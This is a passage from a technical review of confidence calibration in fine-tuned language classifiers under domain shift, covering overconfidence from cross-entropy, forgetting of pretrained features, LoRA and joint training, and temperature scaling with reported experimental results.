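Newer methods have improved little on MaxProb for text. Heng and Soh fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on Amazon reviews. MaxProb's area was 12.2 on in-domain reviews and 13.9 on a mixture of in-domain and shifted ones. Their best new score, which also uses whether a text lies closer to the training texts that the classifier got right or to those it got wrong, lowered these to 11.9 and 13.6. On photographs, their best score cut MaxProb's average area from 8.4 to 5.0, so a method that helps a lot on images may barely help on text.

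In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) are more favourable to dropout. They trained a multilingual BERT to tell simple texts from complex ones, and abstaining on the most uncertain 10% of texts raised its macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. Plain confidence was competitive in-domain, but it became less reliable on new sources and in languages with little data, where dropout worked better.

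Abstention also works only when the model gets enough answers right. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests models that mark names in financial text. In-domain, 34.3% of sentences contained an error, but the rate fell below 2% among the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence. On a moderately different source, abstaining reduced the error rate from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, but left few sentences answered. On the most distant source, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and ranking by any of the confidence scores failed to isolate a usefully large group of correct ones.

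The direct remedy for a misplaced threshold is to choose a new one using labelled examples from the new source. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) examines how many examples this takes if the developer wants 95% certainty that the risk is at most 10%. Twenty-five are too few even if the model gets them all right, because a model with a 10% error rate would do that 7% of the time. Twenty-nine accepted answers are just enough if all are correct, and any mistake raises the number needed. Combining the new examples with examples from the old source did no better than using the new examples alone.

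## Why fine-tuning makes models overconfident on unfamiliar text

A fine-tuned classifier is usually overconfident on text from a new source, so a confidence threshold that works on familiar text often lets through too many errors there. Researchers have two main explanations, and both may be true. One is that the loss used in fine-tuning keeps rewarding higher confidence after the classifier has learned the labels. The other is that fine-tuning erases features from pretraining that would have kept confidence lower. The first explanation suggests limiting confidence directly, and the second suggests keeping the model close to its pretrained state.

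### Why the logits keep growing

Cross-entropy loss depends on the probability of the correct label, and that probability can always get closer to 100%. Doubling or tripling the three logits from the earlier softmax example leaves the predicted label unchanged but has a large effect on the loss:

| Logits | Confidence | Loss if the first label is correct | Loss if the third label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
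| 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 78.6% | 0.24 | 3.24 |
| 4.0, 1.0, −2.0 | 95.0% | 0.05 | 6.05 |
| 6.0, 1.5, −3.0 | 98.9% | 0.01 | 9.01 |

When the answer is right, larger logits always lower the loss. If *y* is the correct label and *s* is a number that multiplies all the logits, the loss changes with *s* at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{ds} = -\Bigl(z_y - \sum_k p_k z_k\Bigr).$$

The sum is an average of the logits, weighted by their probabilities, so it is below the largest logit unless all the logits are equal. The rate is therefore negative for every correctly classified example, however confident the classifier is. It moves toward zero as confidence approaches 100%, which slows the growth of the logits but doesn't stop it.

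During training, only misclassified examples push a classifier's confidence down. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the same confidence to a large group of training examples. The group's average loss is lowest when that confidence equals the share it classifies correctly, so training moves confidence towards accuracy on the *training* examples. After several passes, a large network might classify 99.5% of those correctly, but only 90% of new texts from the same source and 75% of texts from another source. If its confidence is about 99.5% on all three, it is overconfident by about 9.5 points in-domain and 24.5 points out-of-domain.

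This fits Kong and colleagues' explanation that BERT was poorly calibrated on newsgroup posts because it overfit its training set. A model that overfits makes hardly any mistakes on its training data, so few errors remain to lower its confidence.

A large model can even fit labels that people dispute. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) trained several models on 20,000 ordinary SNLI pairs and about 1,200 disputed pairs from ChaosNLI, using the majority vote as the training label. Under full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, RoBERTa's loss fell even on the pairs annotators disagreed on most, and its mean confidence reached 96%.

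*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in an image classifier. Early in training, the network had low confidence on some photographs. With further training, its confidence on these rose until it nearly matched its confidence on the easy photographs.

### Confidence over the course of training

*A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) tracks this process in text classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and T5-base, a Google model that reads and generates text, on four tasks: film reviews, natural language inference, news topics and Yahoo questions. Early in training, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. Later, accuracy levels off while confidence keeps rising, so ECE increases. Confidence in wrong answers rises throughout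 training.

They also tested the MNLI classifiers on two datasets designed to defeat such models. HANS targets invalid shortcuts, such as relying on shared words, and ANLI contains items that people wrote to fool a model. T5 gave these results:

| Test data | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5% | 94.9% | 84.1% |
| HANS | 55.1% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
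| ANLI | 31.3% | 85.6% | 86.4% |

Accuracy was 55 points lower on ANLI than on MNLI, but mean confidence was only 9 points lower. On ANLI, T5 was slightly less confident in its right answers (83.8%) than in its wrong ones.

If confidence stays high whatever the text, calibration should improve on a new source that is easier than the old one. Chen and colleagues tested this by training on DynaSent, a deliberately difficult sentiment dataset, and testing on two easier sets of reviews. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 85.5% and 87.9%, and its ECE fell from 17.1 points to 12.5 and 9.3. The ordinary T5 model's ECE fell from 8.4 to 4.5 on one set but rose to 8.7 on the other, although Chen and colleagues write that ECE fell for every method they tried. Unfamiliar text therefore doesn't always make calibration worse, and its difficulty matters at least as much as its unfamiliarity.

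One of their findings complicates the idea that pretraining improves calibration. On film reviews and news, pretrained networks had lower ECE than the same networks trained from random starting weights, but they had hardly any advantage on MNLI or Yahoo questions. The pretrained networks were also more confident in their wrong answers on all four tasks. These comparisons used in-domain test data, so they don't contradict the out-of-domain advantage that Desai and Durrett found.

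### The forgetting argument

He and colleagues argue that the pretrained model already represents uncertainty well and that fine-tuning destroys this ability. Their argument has three premises:

1. The pretrained model is well calibrated when it predicts masked words, even on text from different domains.
2. Fine-tuning maps texts from different domains onto similar features, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart.
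3. As a result, its confidence on foreign text rises along with its confidence on familiar text.

They conclude that preserving the pretrained features should improve calibration.

**Masked words.** He and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in seven datasets and had the pretrained RoBERTa-base predict them. Its ECE was 3.9 points on Wikipedia text, which was part of its pretraining data. The other six datasets are the familiar three pairs, so the results can be set beside the ECE of their fine-tuned classifiers:

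| Text | Pretrained model, masked words | Fine-tuned classifier, labels |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 2.99 | 2.21 |
| MNLI (out-of-domain) | 2.68 | 4.06 |
| QQP (in-domain) | 4.23 | 2.44 |
| TwitterPPDB (out-of-domain) | 7.52 | 10.09 |
| SWAG (in-domain) | 5.67 | 1.38 |
| HellaSWAG (out-of-domain) | 3.18 | 8.80 |

These numbers support the claim about masked words, though the claim is somewhat exaggerated. Masking half the tokens instead of 15% raised ECE by less than 3 points on every dataset. But "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" describe the classifier's training data, and RoBERTa's pretraining text was so large and varied that photo captions and government documents may be familiar to it. It did worst on tweets, which are probably the least like its pretraining text.

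The evidence that fine-tuning makes features from different domains more similar comes from one RoBERTa model fine-tuned on QQP. He et al. plotted the model's features for several datasets with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions. The datasets formed distinct clusters before fine-tuning and were much harder to separate afterwards. This is the weakest of the three premises because t-SNE can distort distances and the paper gives no numerical measure of how well the domains could be separated.

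The same model's mean confidence on Quora questions, tweets and Wikipedia text rose during training. It was highest throughout on the Wikipedia text, which is unrelated to the task, and reached nearly 100% there after three passes through the training data.

This result is striking, but it may be specific to paraphrase detection. Ordinary Wikipedia text is unlikely to consist of two sentences with the same meaning, so a confident answer of "not a paraphrase" would be reasonable. The published plots show the classifier's confidence but not which label it chose. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with other tasks, using extracts from novels (BookCorpus) and strings of random words. The table gives mean confidence:

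| Model and training data | Own test data | Novels | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews (2 labels) | 98.3% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| T5, film reviews (2 labels) | 98.0% | 93.4% | 84.5% |
| RoBERTa, Yahoo questions (10 labels) | 90.2% | 72.2% | 78.5% |
| T5, Yahoo questions (10 labels) | 82.8% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

All four classifiers were far too confident on meaningless input, but less confident than on their own test data. Fine-tuned models therefore keep some sensitivity to unfamiliar text, though how much depends heavily on the task.

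### From masked words to labels

Even if all three premises hold, a model's calibration on masked words may have little to do with its calibration on labels. In the table of masked-word results, the pretrained model is better calibrated on HellaSWAG than on SWAG, but the fine-tuned classifier is far worse calibrated on HellaSWAG than on SWAG. On all three training sources, the classifier is better calibrated at its own task than the pretrained model is at predicting words, so fine-tuning doesn't damage calibration in general.

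Predicting the next word in a sentence is similar to predicting a masked one, and larger language models are well calibrated at it too. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports an ECE below 10 points for next-word prediction in models of every size in one family. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the same models scored only slightly better than chance, and their ECE depended on their size even though their accuracies were similar, so their calibration at predicting words evidently didn't determine their calibration at answering questions.

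The probabilities a pretrained model gives to label words can also be badly skewed. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) classified news articles with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, without fine-tuning or examples. Correcting this skew raised accuracy from 44.7% to 63.2%.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) proposes that calibration on words carries over to whole answers when the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over the possible meanings. The theory covers models trained with cross-entropy, including by supervised fine-tuning, as long as the test questions resemble the training data. It gives no reason to think that fine-tuning must ruin in-domain calibration, but it does not guarantee that a model will be calibrated on text from a new source.

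Chen and colleagues turned classification into masked-word prediction. For a film review, the model had to complete the phrase "It was ..." with "good" or "bad". Their models kept the output format of pretraining but still became overconfident. Replacing the word-prediction layer with a new classification layer therefore can't be the whole cause, although the encoder's features may still have changed.

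Some evidence from a larger model supports the forgetting account. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) compared Google's PaLM with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. On questions from datasets outside the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned version was much more accurate, but its answer probabilities had a higher ECE and were worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The paper suggests that fine-tuning favours particular tasks over the full range of pretraining text. But the model still had some information about its uncertainty. Sampling several answers to each question and measuring their agreement gave by far the best coverage at 80% accuracy.

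### Keeping the model close to its pretrained state

He and colleagues tested their conclusion with several existing methods and one of their own. Three of the existing methods freeze the pretrained weights and train a small number of new ones:

- **Adapters** are small networks inserted after each part of every encoder layer.
- **LoRA** adds a trainable correction to some of the weight matrices. It replaces a matrix *W* with *W* + *cBA*, where *c* is a fixed number and *B* and *A* are thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824.
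- **Prefix tuning** adds trainable vectors to the attention layers, where they act like extra tokens at the start of the text.

Two methods train all the weights, *w*, but pull them towards their pretrained values, *w*₀. Pretrained weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖*w* − *w*₀‖² to the loss. Mixout randomly resets weights to their pretrained values at every training step, and He and colleagues reset each weight with 90% probability.

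Their own method, joint training, continues the masked-word task during fine-tuning:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + a \times \text{masked-word loss}$$

The text for the masked-word task can come from the classification dataset or from Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia version below, the model learns to match the pretrained model's probabilities for each hidden word instead of just the word itself, a technique called distillation. Both versions also penalise large feature vectors. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in percent and then ECE in points, averaged over five runs of RoBERTa-base:

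| Method | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.9 / 2.21 | 79.9 / 4.06 | 91.3 / 2.44 | 86.2 / 10.09 | 84.0 / 1.38 | 43.0 / 8.80 |
| Adapters | 91.3 / 1.32 | 79.2 / 1.98 | 90.2 / 1.37 | 85.6 / 9.84 | 82.4 / 3.25 | 43.9 / 11.13 |
| LoRA | 89.9 / 1.28 | 77.5 / 1.70 | 88.5 / 1.05 | 85.5 / 8.55 | 80.0 / 5.12 | 43.2 / 4.38 |
| Prefix tuning | 89.1 / 1.68 | 76.1 / 1.53 | 87.7 / 1.46 | 85.3 / 8.02 | 80.7 / 4.20 | 42.9 / 5.76 |
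| Pretrained weight decay | 91.1 / 1.71 | 78.4 / 0.87 | 90.0 / 1.25 | 85.3 / 8.01 | 84.2 / 1.29 | 42.7 / 8.21 |
| Mixout | 90.7 / 1.70 | 78.8 / 1.14 | 89.8 / 1.17 | 83.7 / 5.75 | 83.2 / 0.78 | 45.2 / 7.52 |
| Joint training, task text | 92.0 / 0.67 | 79.9 / 1.26 | 90.4 / 0.57 | 86.7 / 6.49 | 84.5 / 0.91 | 43.8 / 7.64 |
| Joint training, Wikipedia | 91.7 / 1.09 | 79.4 / 1.20 | 90.5 / 0.91 | 86.5 / 1.27 | 83.5 / 1.94 | 44.8 / 5.23 |

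Out-of-domain ECE is lower than under full fine-tuning in 20 of 21 comparisons, all except adapters on HellaSWAG. The largest improvement is on TwitterPPDB, where joint training with Wikipedia text cuts ECE from 10.09 points to 1.27 while accuracy hardly changes.

The methods that freeze the weights do less well on SWAG. LoRA raises in-domain ECE there from 1.38 to 5.12 points and lowers accuracy by 4 points. LoRA may make the model less confident on every text, which would leave it underconfident on SWAG and less overconfident on HellaSWAG. The paper doesn't report mean confidence, so its table isn't enough to confirm this.

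The comparison is also biased towards joint training, because He et al. chose its settings using labelled validation data from both the old and the new source, but chose the learning rates for adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning by in-domain accuracy alone. A developer without labelled Twitter data couldn't tune joint training this way and might not get an ECE near 1.27. Because label frequencies differ between Quora and Twitter, errors in opposite directions may also cancel out in that figure.

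### Do preserved features explain the improvement?

All these methods also make it harder for the model to fit the training labels, which would limit the growth of the logits even if forgetting played no part. He et al. found that giving the masked-word loss more weight kept features closer to their pretrained values and lowered ECE. But this also gives the classification loss relatively less weight, so the lower ECE is consistent with both reduced forgetting and limited logit growth.

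Changing the text used for the masked-word task is a better test, because the choice of text shouldn't matter if joint training works only by weakening the classification loss. Without distillation, Wikipedia text gave an ECE of 2.86 points on TwitterPPDB, compared with 6.49 for task text. The choice of text made almost no difference on MNLI (1.19 and 1.26) and none on HellaSWAG (7.64 for both). The Twitter result supports the forgetting account, though the settings for the two versions weren't identical. Classifiers jointly trained on Wikipedia text were also less confident on extracts from novels, which neither version had seen during fine-tuning. The cause could be preserved features or just more varied training text.

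Two other results count against forgetting as the main cause. Joint training on task text kept foreign text clearly separate in the feature plots, but the classifier was still highly confident on the foreign text. So separate features aren't enough to lower confidence, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples and doesn't try to preserve pretrained features, has an ECE of only 1.86 points on HellaSWAG in their comparison, lower than any method in the table above.

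Freezing the pretrained weights doesn't prevent overconfidence either. When Chen and colleagues made adapters larger, accuracy stayed about the same while confidence and ECE rose. When they increased the number of trainable vectors placed before the text, a method similar to prefix tuning, accuracy and confidence rose together and ECE fell. The results probably differed because the adapters already had enough capacity to fit the task, while the trainable vectors didn't.

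### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of LoRA give mixed results. Trojan and Gebala (2026), in *HypeLoRA*, compared it with full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large on six in-domain tasks. LoRA had lower ECE on four, including a question-answering task (3.6 points, compared with 7.2), and higher ECE on film reviews and a small inference dataset. In Steele's experiment, a small LoRA correction left RoBERTa's mean confidence at 76%, compared with 96% after full fine-tuning, and its loss on the most disputed pairs rose instead of falling. But Steele used the same learning rate for both methods, a tenth of the rate that He and colleagues chose for LoRA on SNLI, so LoRA's low confidence may be due to too little training.

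LoRA also leaves larger models overconfident under shift. When Xie and colleagues used it to fine-tune Llama3-8B on easy science questions, the model's ECE was 6.5 points on those questions and 25.4 on commonsense questions. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which replaces LoRA's fixed corrections with probability distributions, starts from the observation that fine-tuning often makes language models overconfident.

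*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes the overconfidence to training examples that the model could already answer before fine-tuning. This fits the behaviour of cross-entropy, because the model learns little from such examples and mostly becomes more confident. The explanation is nearly the opposite of the forgetting account, since it locates the cause in what the model still knows.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that low learning rates in fine-tuning help to preserve pretrained features. This strengthens the case that developers can prevent forgetting, but the paper does not test whether doing so improves calibration. The finding also makes comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning harder to interpret when their learning rates differ, as they did by a factor of 10 to 20 in He and colleagues' experiments.

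*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning greatly reduces forgetting, which is the same idea as joint training on Wikipedia text. Joint training takes 1.5 to 2 times as long as full fine-tuning and needs some of the original pretraining text, which a developer may not have. Generative language models can produce a substitute, because their samples approximate their pretraining data. An encoder such as RoBERTa isn't built to generate text, so its developers would still need suitable documents.

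## Temperature scaling under domain shift

Joint training and the other methods that preserve pretrained features all act during fine-tuning. Temperature scaling corrects a classifier that has already finished training. It divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The logits 3, 1 and 0 give these probabilities:

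| *T* | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 1.2 | 78.7% | 14.9% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| 3.61 | 49.7% | 28.6% | 21.7% |

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number, which doesn't change their order. The predicted label is therefore the same at every temperature, and so is accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear correction of the logits has this property. Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit of a two-label classifier by one number and then adds another, can change the predicted label.

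A developer who has only the probabilities, not the logits, can still use temperature scaling, but rounding can make the fitted temperature unreliable. Khan and Misri used probabilities rounded to four decimals, many of which were exactly zero. For questions with 12 options, their best temperature ranged from 2.25 to 4.20 depending on the tiny value they substituted for the zeros.

### Fitting the temperature

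The developer runs the fine-tuned classifier on labelled examples it wasn't trained on, and searches for the *T* that gives the lowest average log loss. Desai and Durrett tried values in steps of 0.01. The search is fast because the logits only need to be computed once.

Temperature scaling minimises the same loss as fine-tuning. It adjusts only one number, using examples on which the classifier still makes its usual mistakes, whereas fine-tuning uses examples that the classifier learns to label almost perfectly.

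If a two-label classifier's logits always differ by 3, its confidence is always 95.3%. If it is right on 90% of the held-out examples, the log loss is lowest when confidence is also 90%, at *T* = 3/ln 9 = 1.37. Mattei and Loureiro show that when confidence varies from text to text, the best *T* makes the observed loss equal to the expected loss if the classifier's probabilities were true. They also show that there is only one such *T* if the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong.

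### When the in-domain temperature meets new text

Guo and colleagues, who popularised temperature scaling, assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) points out that a developer who keeps the in-domain temperature for a new source assumes that one correction suits both domains.

Suppose the two-label classifier is right on only 75% of texts from a new source, while its logits still differ by 3. The in-domain temperature lowers its confidence from 95.3% to 90%, so its overconfidence drops from 20.3 points to 15. Lowering its confidence to 75% would require a temperature of 3/ln 3 = 2.73. The in-domain temperature corrects the overconfidence the classifier already had on in-domain texts, but not the overconfidence that the shift adds.

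Desai and Durrett fitted temperatures in-domain and applied them to the new sources. They also looked for the best temperature on each new source. The ECE columns give the error in points before and after scaling with the in-domain temperature:

| Shift | Model | In-domain ECE | Out-of-domain ECE | In-domain *T* | Best *T* on new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MNLI | BERT | 2.54 → 1.14 | 7.03 → 3.61 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
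| | RoBERTa | 1.93 → 0.84 | 3.62 → 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| QQP to TwitterPPDB | BERT | 2.71 → 0.97 | 8.51 → 7.15 | 1.34 | 2.91 |
| | RoBERTa | 2.33 → 0.88 | 9.55 → 7.86 | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| SWAG to HellaSWAG | BERT | 2.49 → 0.85 | 12.62 → 12.83 | 0.99 | 3.61 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.76 → 0.76 | 11.93 → 11.22 | 1.10 | 2.77 |

The temperature fitted in-domain is close to the best one for MNLI, and scaling with it removes about half of the calibration error. On HellaSWAG, the in-domain temperature did not reduce BERT's error, because BERT needed almost no correction on SWAG and a very large one on HellaSWAG.

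The HellaSWAG temperatures should be read with some caution. A temperature of 0.99 changes a four-choice confidence by at most about 0.4 points, so it can't have cut BERT's ECE on SWAG from 2.49 to 0.85. The 0.99 is probably an average over training runs that needed corrections in opposite directions. It is also unclear which half of HellaSWAG produced the temperature of 3.61. On the half in Desai and Durrett's appendix, BERT's uncorrected ECE was only 2.24, and a temperature fitted there would probably have been much lower.

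Desai and Durrett suggest that larger shifts may call for higher temperatures. Twitter doesn't fit this well if shift is measured by accuracy, because BERT lost less than 3 points there, yet its best temperature more than doubled. The change in label frequencies may be responsible. By the earlier calculation, correcting for it means subtracting 0.88 from the "paraphrase" logit. Temperature scaling can only rescale the logits, so the best it can do is lower confidence in both answers.

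Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, tested BERT-base, four smaller versions of BERT, and ALBERT, a compact relative that uses the same weights in every layer, on the first two shifts. They chose the temperature that minimized ECE, rather than log loss, on held-out in-domain data.

| Model | SNLI ECE, unscaled | MNLI ECE | QQP ECE, unscaled | TwitterPPDB ECE |
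|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2.61 | 19.64 → 18.34 | 3.06 | 8.89 → 7.70 |
| BERT-mini | 3.64 | 15.61 → 12.92 | 2.79 | 10.03 → 8.07 |
| BERT-small | 3.63 | 14.55 → 11.16 | 3.87 | 9.01 → 7.50 |
| BERT-medium | 4.46 | 15.43 → 9.38 | 3.08 | 8.84 → 7.62 |
| ALBERT | 0.86 | 8.36 → 8.13 | 1.03 | 8.05 → 7.69 |
| BERT-base | 2.70 | 7.25 → 4.06 | 1.54 | 7.59 → 7.09 |

Temperature scaling lowered calibration error in all twelve cases, but it helps least when a model is already well calibrated in-domain. BERT-medium had the largest error on SNLI, and scaling reduced its error on MNLI by 6 points. ALBERT was almost perfectly calibrated on SNLI, so the temperature fitted there changed little, and 8 points of error remained on MNLI.

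### Why it still came first

Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with test-time dropout, ensembles and a variational last layer, which treats the weights of that layer as uncertain. Temperature scaling lowered ECE the most, even though they fitted the temperature on in-domain data. It also doesn't change the predicted labels and adds almost no computation, whereas an ensemble requires several fine-tuned models and dropout requires several passes over each text. They recommend temperature scaling for these reasons.

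They also found larger gains out-of-domain than in-domain, which seems hard to reconcile with the HellaSWAG result. Part of the explanation is that there is more error to remove out-of-domain. The same temperature also changes middling confidences more than very high ones. At *T* = 1.2, the top-class confidence for logits of 6, 1 and 0 drops only from 99.1% to 97.8%, while for logits of 3, 1 and 0 it drops by almost 6 points. A classifier tends to be less confident on unfamiliar text, so a temperature fitted on in-domain data has a larger effect on that text.

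Temperature scaling can reduce ECE by more points under domain shift than in-domain, yet remove a smaller share of the error. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2018) tested image classifiers, including one that sorted photographs into mammals, birds, fish, and reptiles and amphibians. In-domain temperature scaling cut this classifier's ECE from 4.8 points to 1.2 on kinds of animal it had seen in training, and from 18.7 to 11.8 on new kinds. The drop on new kinds was almost twice as large in points, but it removed only 37% of the error, compared with 75% on familiar kinds. A developer can use Xiao and colleagues' ranking to choose which method to try first, but the result may still be poorly calibrated.

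### Borrowed corrections for judges and altered text

Afrin and Shihab tested transferred corrections on a different kind of model: language models used as judges, which read an answer to a question and state the probability that it is correct. The main experiment used eight small open models and eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. For each model and each ordered pair of tasks, they fitted a correction on 24 items from the first task and tested it on 24 items from the second, for a total of 448 transfers.

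| Correction | Data used to fit it | Change in Brier score | ECE (points) | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 39.3 | |
| Temperature | One other task | −0.147 | 28.1 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 27.1 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 items from the new task | −0.171 | 25.4 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | One other task | −0.052 | 37.1 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 items from the new task | −0.136 | 25.7 | 12% |

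Afrin and Shihab stress the contrast between 9% for a temperature fitted on the new task and 34% for Platt scaling fitted on an old one. But with temperature scaling fitted on an old task instead, the figure is 13%, and its confidence interval overlaps widely with that of the 9%. A temperature fitted on a single other task brings 86% of the improvement in Brier score.

Temperature scaling probably transfers well here because the judges are very overconfident on most tasks, so flattening their scores helps on almost any task. Platt scaling also adds a constant, which transfers less well because it depends on how often answers were correct on the old task. In a fifth of the fits on old tasks, Platt scaling multiplied the scores by almost zero, which gives every answer nearly the same probability. With four stronger judges, whose raw scores were better, Platt scaling fitted on an old task raised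 the average Brier score and did harm in 55% of transfers.

These figures may not carry over to fine-tuned classifiers. An ECE of 39 points is three times BERT's on HellaSWAG, so even a crude correction could help a lot. Unlike the Brier scores, the ECE figures are also inflated, since even a perfectly calibrated judge would score over 10 points on 24 items.

Anyone who recalibrates a classifier has to choose its threshold again, because better probabilities can lead to worse decisions at the old threshold. Afrin and Shihab accepted answers scored at 50% or more and assigned penalties to mistakes and abstentions. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below the threshold, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

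Khan and Misri's test with capitalised support requests is closer to ordinary text classification. They fitted a histogram binning map on the clean text and applied it to the capitalised text, where the decision model Laya had a calibration error of 26.0 points. The error fell to 16.9 points, compared with 11.6 for a map fitted on the capitalised text. The map fitted on clean text therefore achieved 9.1 of the possible 14.4 points of improvement, or 63%. Because the test used histogram binning, the result is evidence about recalibration in general rather than temperature scaling in particular.

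For the version of Laya that Khan and Misri had fine-tuned further, the clean-text map reduced error on capitalised text from 20.2 points to 16.0. A map fitted on capitalised text reduced it to 9.1, so the clean-text map achieved a smaller share of the possible improvement, only 38%. This version's error on clean text was just 5.6 points, so, as with ALBERT, an in-domain fit had little to correct. Both results overstate how well the clean-text maps transfer, because Khan and Misri fitted them on clean copies of the same items they later capitalised.

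In another test, they fitted temperatures on six of their seven evaluation sets and applied them to the seventh, rotating through all seven. The calibration error fell from 14.3 points to 9.9, which is 63% of the reduction achieved when the fitting data included items from every set and the error fell to 7.3. The error rose on two of the sets, including the multilingual one.

### A few labels from the new source

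The most reliable remedy is to fit the temperature on labelled text from the new source. Li and Hoiem recommend a small validation set sampled differently from the training data. The set can be smaller when the temperature fitted on the original source is further off. Fitting *T* roughly amounts to setting mean confidence to the accuracy observed in the sample. If the true accuracy is 73.5%, as for BERT on MNLI, the accuracy in a sample of 16 texts will be off by about 9 points on average. That matters little for a judge with an ECE of 39, but it would make BERT's calibration worse, since the SNLI temperature already reduces its calibration error on MNLI to 3.6 points. With 100 texts, the sample accuracy is still off by about 3.5 points on average, so BERT's developer would need several hundred labels to do clearly better than the SNLI temperature.

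Fitting *T* on a small sample can also fail if the classifier gets every labelled example right. The log loss then keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, so the fitted classifier gives every answer 100% confidence. A classifier with 90% accuracy will get all 16 examples in a sample of 16 right about 19% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro mention the simple safeguard of never letting *T* fall below 1.

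A single temperature cannot correct a classifier on a source that mixes texts needing opposite corrections, even with enough labels from that source. Laya was overconfident on questions with 12 options and underconfident on those with three to five. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised its overall ECE from 7.3 points to 17.3, while fitting a separate temperature to each group of questions lowered it to 3.9. Ten labelled items per group were enough for most of the improvement. The average calibration error across groups fell from 14.3 points without correction to 8.9 with ten items per group and 7.8 with 320.

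*Baszta* (2026) gives better evidence for refitting decision thresholds on a new source than for temperature scaling, although it presents its results as another success for temperature scaling under shift. It tests a Polish safety classifier that decides separately for each category of harmful content whether a text belongs to it. Platt scaling fitted in-domain gave a macro-F1 of only 0.22 on text from a new source. Fitting temperatures and thresholds together on 172 texts from that source raised macro-F1 on the other 348 from 0.493 to 0.699. However, F1 depends only on the classifier's decisions, and a temperature alone can't move a yes-or-no probability across 50%. Any threshold on the rescaled scores also corresponds to some threshold on the original ones, so the same decisions could be reached without temperature scaling.

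### Reweighting examples from the old source

Unlabelled text from a new source is usually easy to get. Park, Bastani and colleagues use it in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) to weight the old labelled examples. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* describes the same approach in TransCal, which Wang and colleagues published, also in 2020. Both methods weight each old example by the ratio of the new source's $p(x)$ to the old one's, then choose the temperature that minimises the weighted calibration error.

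In the earlier example, two groups of texts both get 80% confidence but differ in accuracy. An ordinary fit on the old source gives *T* = 1. With the weights of 0.2 and 1.8 calculated there, the weighted accuracy of the old examples is 72%, which matches the true accuracy on the new source. With two labels, the weighted fit gives *T* = 1.47, which lowers confidence from 80% to 72%.

Nobody knows the two probabilities for real texts, so developers estimate their ratio by training a second classifier to tell old texts from new ones. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a text a probability *c* of being new, the text's weight is *c*/(1 − *c*). Park and colleagues also apply temperature scaling to the second classifier, which makes sense because its probabilities determine the weights.

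Reweighting assumes that the sources overlap and differ only by covariate shift. Park and colleagues encourage overlap by learning features that look alike in both sources, but this doesn't ensure that the features relate to the labels in the same way. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) tests weighted versions of Platt and temperature scaling on image classifiers, using calibration fitted on labelled data from the new source as the gold standard.

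Afrin and Shihab tested whether the weights help with text. In a simulation designed to make weighting necessary, weighted Platt scaling cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as good as with the true weights. On their real tasks, the score was 0.362 with or without weighting. The second classifier could distinguish the tasks almost perfectly, so it gave all the old texts tiny, nearly equal weights. After rescaling, the weighted fit was effectively the same as an unweighted one.

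### Fitting on altered or unrelated examples

A developer who has no text from the new source can make the calibration data harder to classify. One method for images applies random distortions to the validation photographs before fitting. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* notes that this method can prepare a classifier only for shifts that resemble the distortions.

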